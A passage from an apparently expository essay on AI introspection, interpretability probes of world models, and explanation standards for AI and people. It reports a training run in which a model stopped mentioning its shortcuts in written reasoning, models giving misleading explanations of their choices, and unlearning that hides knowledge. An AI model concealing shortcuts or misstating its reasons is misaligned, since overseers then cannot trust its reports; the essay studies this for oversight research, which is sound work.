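The successes depended on favourable conditions. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones could dominate its answer. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. But injection did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so the successes did not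 simply reflect a tendency to agree.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. By default the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand, the model tended to accept the word as its own and defend it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and someone who altered that state could mislead the model about what it had intended.

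Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in the state, since injecting "love" might make it write "I am thinking about love" just by making the word more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this last requirement, and most of the dispute is about it.

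### Detecting that something is wrong

Singh and colleagues argue that models may detect injections only as something odd, without distinguishing a change in their own state from a strange prompt. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. They used open models because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations.

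When the only choices were to report an injection or to report that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B behaved as Claude had, but it also labelled some of the strange prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third choice, for interference with the text, it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B usually answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported interference of either kind. Claude might do better than these models, but a model could pass Lindsey's original test without being able to tell a change in its state from a change in its input.

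Lindsey and others have since studied the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injections across varied prompts without false alarms. The models did this best in the assistant role, which they learn after their initial training on text. Singh and colleagues accept that this work found a circuit that responds to anomalies, but point out that such a circuit doesn't necessarily monitor the model's own thoughts.

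Even if a model does detect an injection, it may be unable to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar gap. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

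The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, 3,542 (75%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct names tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. They conclude that the injection itself pushes the model towards the right word as it writes, while a separate signal lets it detect only that something is unusual. Lindsey had found something similar with random patterns that represented no known concept. When the patterns were strong enough, Claude detected 9 in 100 and named unrelated things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

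Some of the detections were probably not real. At one of the settings where the models seemed most sensitive, Qwen also reported that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of its coherent answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think some detection is genuine. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because the signal that something has happened is real but the account of what it was is invented. An overseer could use such a signal as an alarm, but would need another method to find out what triggered it.

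### A test of privileged access

Singh and colleagues also give a formal condition that any evidence of privileged access must meet. Write t for the text a model receives, h(t) for the internal state it produces and y for the fact that the model has to report. Then

I(t; y) must be low, and I(h(t); y) must be high

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, y must be hard to predict from the text and easy to predict from the internal state.

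An undisturbed model cannot meet this condition if outsiders have unlimited resources. The model computes its internal state from the text, so anyone with a copy of it and enough time could compute y too. The condition therefore has to concern outsiders with limited resources. Song and colleagues make this explicit by asking whether a model is more reliable about itself than any outside method that uses no more computation. Concept injection meets the condition automatically, because the text is the same whether or not someone injects a concept, so no one can infer y from the text.

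Some experiments don't establish whether a model is monitoring its own activations or just judging the text it reads. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to label new sentences. It did much better than chance. But in one version, the labels came from a detector that the researchers had trained to separate moral from immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you", so the model could have succeeded by judging the acts.

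Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the detector. Its output still reflected the model's internal state but was unrelated to morality, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level it would get by always giving the most common label. In another version, the labels came from the main way the activations varied, without any moral categories. Simple classifiers given only the model's initial representation of the words then did about as well as the model itself, so an outsider could do the task without access to the later layers.

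### Predicting what a model will do

A model that understands its own behaviour should also be able to predict it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark called Introspect-Bench to test this with four tasks. Without writing out any reasoning, a model had to:

- predict a particular word in its own answer, such as the fifth;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length;
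- pick which of five similar questions had produced one of its answers;
- write clues to a secret word from which a fresh copy of itself could guess the word.

On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The clue task contributed little, because nearly every model scored above 90% on it.

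On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 came closer to its eventual verdict when it tried to predict that verdict than when it answered immediately. So it had some information about where its reasoning would lead that its immediate answer did not reflect.

Naphade and colleagues also found one way such knowledge could arise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then predicted those words more accurately when asked what its first word would be, though they had never trained it to make such predictions. A model may therefore predict its own answers by reusing what training taught it to say, without observing its internal processes.

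The other models in this comparison had no special training on the model they were predicting. Felix Binder and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they trained one model on another's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald report that the trained model still predicted the other model's behaviour less accurately than that model predicted its own. This is good evidence that a model can have privileged access to its own behaviour. But a model could predict its answer by working it out internally, without learning why it gives that answer.

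### Explanations that help others predict

In practice, an overseer needs to know whether a model's explanation makes its behaviour easier to predict. Researchers used to test explanations by adding a misleading hint to a question and, when the model followed the hint, checking whether its explanation mentioned it. Newer models rarely follow such hints, so this test has become less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain.

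Suppose a model predicts that a patient does not have heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first will answer about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the gain is

NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, which gives a score of about 0.33 (0.10 / 0.30). Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would score 1, and misleading ones that lowered accuracy would score below 0.

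Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped them predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gains were largest on questions about diabetes (43%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

The observer control replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The gains were averaged over the three best models in each family.

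| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models in every family explained themselves better than outsiders did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But a different model that gave the same answer could provide about nine-tenths of the explanations' benefit by explaining its own answer. Nisbett and Wilson's observers likewise gave much the same explanations as the participants. The remaining advantage might come from introspection, though Mayne and colleagues note that models may instead have learned facts about themselves during training.

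Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again, and would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

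Some errors arise because models answer inconsistently, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have gained 78%. The model's explanations gained 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

### Training explanations to keep up with behaviour

Researchers can train a model to explain itself more faithfully, but training also changes the model's behaviour, so the explanations it learns from go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanations can keep up with these changes in behaviour.

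Researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded how the hint affected its answers. They then trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what, using the recorded answers to determine the correct explanations. During this training they also penalised it for changing its answers to the questions, but its answers still drifted somewhat. When its old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although all its training explanations described the old.

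The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct and the researchers varied whether the story was in the first or third person. It was 63% when they varied the stated role of a user whose request the model might refuse. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

Guo and colleagues also trained the model on explanations of another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Only 53% of these explanations matched the correct ones for Qwen. The trained model still explained itself better than it explained either original model, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. In a further test, they taught it to answer nonsense questions without giving it any explanations of those answers. It explained 90.5% of the answers correctly, while a version that had never seen the nonsense questions explained its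 answers only at chance level.

They then copied activations from one question into another at many points in the network and measured how each copy changed both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanations therefore seem to depend on much of the same internal information as the answers, which was not true of Claude's explanation of addition.

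Each of these models learned to answer only one kind of question, about an influence that the researchers already suspected. Someone has to think to ask what would happen without the hint, and few people would think to ask about an influence like the position of a pair of stockings.

### Whether these studies lack an observer control

Several studies of machine introspection have kept Nisbett and Wilson's observer control, despite a complaint that the research has dropped it. Song and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues compared models with other models, and Singh and colleagues compared them with classifiers that saw only the input. Guo and colleagues instead compared a model with its own earlier version. The concept injection experiments have no outside observer, but an observer who saw only the text could do no better than guess.

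A fairer complaint is that the outside observers often know too little about the person or model they are judging. Morris and colleagues let each observer watch all 100 of a participant's choices. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, the outside models explained their own answers and had not studied the model whose explanations theirs replaced. Seeing a hundred of that model's earlier answers might have helped them close the gap of two to four percentage points. Until someone tests this, the small advantage models have in explaining themselves is weak evidence of privileged access.

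### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can help produce the answer, because the model uses it as input for what it writes next. But it can still misdescribe how the model reached the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the steps sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When Claude was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

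Mayne and colleagues expect that more capable models will be able to do more reasoning in a single pass through the network, so the models' answers may depend less often on the reasoning they write out.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to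 about 46 for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. Anyone who judged the first run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving.

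## Examining an AI world model from outside

Engineers who doubt what a model writes about itself can examine the network that wrote it. A network's neurons are simple units that each combine their inputs into one number, the neuron's activation. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) points out that engineers can record every activation at once, silence or stimulate any neuron, and test how the network responds to any input. Nobody can do this with a living person. Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at a time, and people remember earlier tests, so they can't be tested twice in the same mental state.

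Repeatable tests make causes much easier to trace. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell which of the students who named Tide would have done so without a cue. An engineer can remove the cue and run a copy of the network with any random choices held fixed. If the answer changes, the cue made the difference in that case.

Even with access to the numbers, engineers have to work out which ones represent what before they can find a world model.

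### Finding a board inside a network

The best-known attempt used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter much of the board.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The model learned to produce legal moves without being shown a board or given the rules. This alone doesn't prove that the model tracks the board, because it might rely on statistical patterns in the lists, just as the Manhattan model gave good directions without a consistent street map.

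*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with an analogy. Suppose people playing a board game hear a bird outside the window calling out legal moves, and then find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches their game. They would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the board.

To look for such a grid in the network, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that tries to predict a fact from the network's activations. The simplest type is a linear probe. For each possible state c of a square, it computes a weighted sum of the activations h and picks the state with the highest score:

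score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but a more complex probe predicted the board with high accuracy.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why linear probes had failed to recover the discs' colours. The first researchers had looked for a human description of the board, in terms of black and white. The network used a different but equally good one, representing each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. If m is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and p is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then the disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. A linear probe can add multiples of m and p but can't multiply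 them together, so it can't recover the colour. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes could read the board.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network computed it, since a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a record of the moves. Nanda and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on an untrained network with random connections. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on the random one, training must have made the information easier to read.

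The decisive test is to change the representation and see whether the network's predictions change. Suppose a row is empty, yours, yours, mine. A player can legally move to the empty square because the new disc would trap two of the opponent's. Researchers adjust the activations to represent the last disc as "yours", but leave the input list of moves unchanged. If the network uses this representation, it should stop predicting that move. Nanda and colleagues found that the predicted legal moves did change to fit the edited board.

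### Readable variables that the network does not use

Without that last step, researchers can easily mistake a by-product for part of the mechanism. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls making this mistake with Chris Olah in 2019. They saw an image network's signal for cars spread into neurons for dogs, and concluded that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

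Edits can also be misleading, because a large enough change to the activations may alter the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The Othello result is convincing because its predictions are specific. Editing the representation of one square should affect only the moves that depend on that square.

Even analyses that include interventions can produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running thousands of tests at once. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular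 interpretability methods likewise give plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival explanations. Ruthenis's condition that people be rightly confident requires something like this.

The Othello finding has held up well in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models had learned very similar features. The researchers matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. But they already knew what an Othello board looks like, whereas nobody has a complete list of what to look for in a model of the whole world.

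### Why an AI's concepts might be readable

One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the most efficient concepts depend mainly on the structure of the world and not on the mind that uses them. If so, different minds that study the same subject should arrive at similar concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned only by playing against itself, provides some evidence. Thomas McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from its activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

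Ruthenis also argued in 2023 that a capable system should keep its knowledge in one consistent format. Consider an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them. Arguing may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may show how they think, so the AI does better if it can combine what it knows about the game and the argument. Since any fact might matter to any plan, the AI should store facts where it can use them in every plan. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole world model at once instead of decoding it concept by concept.

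Ruthenis acknowledged that the language models of the time did not match this description. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Similarly, edits to facts about cheese did not carry over to particular cheeses. The models evidently stored related facts separately.

Recent work on individual neurons is more encouraging. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7% have two related jobs,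 and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations make sense in light of how the neuron changed over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many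 neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American place names" would usually distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

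### Size and unfamiliar concepts

The number of neurons is a problem even if each one is readable. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) when allowed the same rise in error. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading those 286,000 neurons would take more than 79 hours for a single token.

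People could avoid inspecting every neuron by chunking neurons into larger units, but they would need reliable descriptions of those units, and these are much less developed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models reveal less in their written reasoning.

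Even a fairly strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would not make all of an AI's concepts understandable to people, as a commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 argument pointed out. Another commenter noted that a world model can describe the same situation in several ways, only some of which match human concepts. Othello is a mild example, since anyone can translate between "mine" and "black". A concept that nobody has needed would be much harder to recognise, and probes can't find it because they must be trained on examples that people have already labelled.

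### Tools for testing world models and ways to build readable ones

Most tools for recording and editing activations are designed for language models, which take in and produce text. Many systems built specifically as world models instead take in images and predict the results of a series of actions. Researchers have had to rewrite their tools for each new design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., June 2026) introduced WorldModelLens, which gives different designs a common interface. Each model must turn an observation into an internal state, step that state forward in time, supply a starting state and draw samples. Other functions, such as choosing actions, are optional.

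Its most useful feature for the human-level standard is intervention replay. An engineer records the model's predictions, changes an internal state at one moment and runs the prediction again. They can then see what future the model would have predicted if it had represented the present differently. To measure how much one activation matters, the tool compares three runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

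Suppose a driving model predicts a 90% chance of collision when shown an obstacle, but 10% when engineers blur the image. They then restore one activation from the first run while the model processes the blurred image, and the prediction rises to 70%. Restoring that activation recovers three-quarters of the effect (0.6 / 0.8).

Challagundla and colleagues demonstrated the full set of analyses on only one model, I-JEPA, which predicts missing parts of images and takes no actions. They have written code to connect the tool to other model designs, but have not yet shown that it gives useful results on a large model that plans.

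Another approach is to build world models with readable variables from the start. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, explain that a network usually spreads a quantity such as speed over many internal variables, each of which also carries parts of other quantities. They propose reserving certain variables for physical quantities and training the network to keep them in step with the world. In symbols, for an observation x, a change f to the scene and the matching change g to the variables,

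encode(f(x)) = g(encode(x))

If a car in the image moves two metres to the left, its position variable should change by two metres and its speed variable should stay the same. Engineers can train on exact measurements where they have them, and otherwise use rough ranges or assume smooth motion. Peper and colleagues tested each of their principles on two benchmarks.

This design makes the named variables much easier to check, but human experts have to choose them. It also includes a section for anything else relevant, which the network learns in the usual unreadable way. Anything the experts failed to think of will end up there, including any new science Ruthenis hopes to extract.

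### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's best players to test whether people can learn concepts they don't already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). Chess suits this test because people have studied it for centuries, programs play it far better than any human, and anyone with a strong program can check a move.

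AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with ones it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them at every step t:

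minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Minimising it leaves most entries at zero, which keeps the concept simple. The researchers didn't have to name the concept or label examples of it.

Many of the directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, for each concept, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept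 only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 1.7% of the original candidates remained (0.024 × 0.729).

The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because some players may know a concept that is missing from the activations from a sample of human games. Schut and colleagues accept that the ideas often combine elements that players already use in other settings.

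An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested whether AlphaZero uses the directions that this method finds. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations towards known strategic concepts, such as vacating a square, it solved more of the puzzles that required those concepts. This is the same kind of evidence as the edited Othello boards, but for human concepts rather than the new ones.

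The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

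| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to tempt the opponent into pushing a pawn, then brought it back. The pawn move weakened the opposing king's defence, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and improved from zero to two out of four on this concept. Another player got worse at a concept that involved giving up material for space. They found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one they considered the right move and rejected it because the opponent could hold on to an extra pawn.

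Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and call it statistically significant. A cruder test, which counts only gains and losses, is less conclusive. If teaching had no effect and every change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be gains about 5% of the time (56 / 1,024).

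A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. The researchers had compared the AI student with one trained on random positions, but they did not give any grandmaster ordinary AlphaZero games to study instead. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it is less likely to affect players who routinely search for unobvious moves. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

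The study is good preliminary evidence that people can learn to use part of a stronger world model, but weaker evidence that they can state what they learned. The researchers describe the bishop concept only loosely, as exploiting weaknesses for long-term ends, and warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. The chick-sexing novices learned from a written rule, whereas the grandmasters learned from examples and may have gained more tacit knowledge. The grandmasters also rank in the top 0.004% of rated players, so an ordinary overseer would start much further behind the model.

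### Comparing outside examination with self-knowledge

Outside examination already does better than human self-knowledge at one of the five kinds of understanding, tracing what caused a judgment. No shopper could have learned by introspection that position affected their choice of stockings. An engineer who suspected a network of the same bias could shuffle the order and rerun the choice thousands of times, then edit the network's activations to find where the influence enters. They could also automatically vary every feature of the input, including features that nobody would think of as a reason.

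Examining a model from outside also does better than human introspection at breaking knowledge into parts. People can't observe any of their own neurons, while researchers can now usefully describe many of the neurons in a language model. Researchers are still far from explaining everything a large model does in terms of those neurons, but nobody can explain their own thoughts that way either.

Engineers can check a network far more thoroughly than a person can check their own judgment, because they can test copies of it on any number of cases. Correcting a network is harder than checking it. Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would expect to see it on a visit there, but the language model edited to place the tower in Rome did not make that connection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the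 methods they examined for making models forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Stating what an AI's world model contains is still harder than stating one's own beliefs. A person can usually say at once whether they think a shop is open or a friend is angry. An engineer needs a probe or a tested description for each such fact, and may have no word for what they find. Using the model's knowledge is harder still. People use their own concepts without effort, but four of the best chess players in the world studied AlphaZero's concepts and still missed its move in more than half of the new puzzles.

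## Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

Engineers can already trace some of a network's judgments better than people can trace their own, but whether they should be required to is a separate question. Philosophers and lawyers have debated a version of it for AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Some of them think it unfair to demand more of a machine than of the official it replaces. The human-level standard applies the same idea to world models, so the same objections may apply.

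### The argument for equal standards

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. It also wanted regulators in fields such as medicine, law and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even less accurate ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, called this a double standard, because human decision-makers in those fields can't explain themselves so fully either. Their argument has four premises:

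1. Human decision-makers are opaque. Neither they nor anyone else can fully describe the processes behind their decisions.
2. People accept human decisions anyway, provided that the decision-maker gives adequate reasons.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.

Some writers conclude that nobody should reject an AI system for failing to give a deeper explanation than a person in the same job would have to give.

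The first premise rests partly on evidence that people confabulate and partly on how courts work. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for support. A sentencing judge can say how much weight each factor received, but not what mental process produced those weights. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of a witness's credibility.

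Peter Norvig, Google's research director, had already made a similar point at a talk in Sydney. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him as saying that when you ask a human, "you're not really getting at the decision process", because people decide first and produce an explanation afterwards. Norvig concluded that explanations are not enough, whether they come from people or machines. Someone refused a loan for lack of collateral can't tell whether the real reason was their skin colour, but an auditor who examines many of the bank's decisions may be able to.

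For the third premise, Zerilli and colleagues borrow examples of explanations a car insurer's system could give a driver. It could list the factors that raised or lowered the predicted risk, give the share of drivers of the same age who qualified for the cheapest insurance, or describe a similar customer who later had an accident. It could also show what would have changed the result, for example that the driver would have qualified if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

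The fourth premise allows strict rules as long as they apply to everyone. A film recommendation system might need only a certificate before use. A parole system would also need regular independent reviews, and so would a human parole board.

### Physical, design and intentional explanations

Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work to explain what makes two reasons the same kind. Dennett described three stances people can take to explain and predict what something does. From the physical stance, they apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, they consider what its parts are for and assume that they work. A small child can operate a video recorder this way, by knowing what each button is supposed to do. From the intentional stance, people treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

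Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could in theory calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits or follow millions of lines of code, but it is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. A good player can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect the computer to choose one of the best four or so. Dennett holds that anything people can usefully predict in this way has beliefs and desires, whether or not an engineer could find a separate part for each belief or desire.

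People normally explain one another from the intentional stance. If Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had overspent and is saving for a home, her friends would learn nothing useful from a scan of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that officials' reasons are also of this kind, and that an AI system doing an official's job should not have to give any other kind of reason.

Zerilli adds in a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, that an explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system would do in other cases. For example, researchers found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. That short explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it is enough to show that the network's answers were unjustified. Other researchers needed only a person's age and number of previous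 convictions to predict the output of an American tool that used 137 variables to assess the risk of reoffending.

However, an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong cause. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a similar tool that relies on ethnicity while its explanation cites age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation might correctly predict 90 of 100 decisions. In a prison where they are unrelated, it might do no better than guessing. Zerilli accepts that such explanations are somewhat misleading but considers them valuable as long as they predict accurately. The prisoners could reasonably disagree, since those who believed the explanation would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

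### A faulty sensor and an unreadable feature

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down. Explained from the intentional stance, the system lowered the nose because it believed the nose was too high, which was sensible given that belief. The mistake was in the design, which relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that only a design explanation reveals this mistake and shows engineers what to change.

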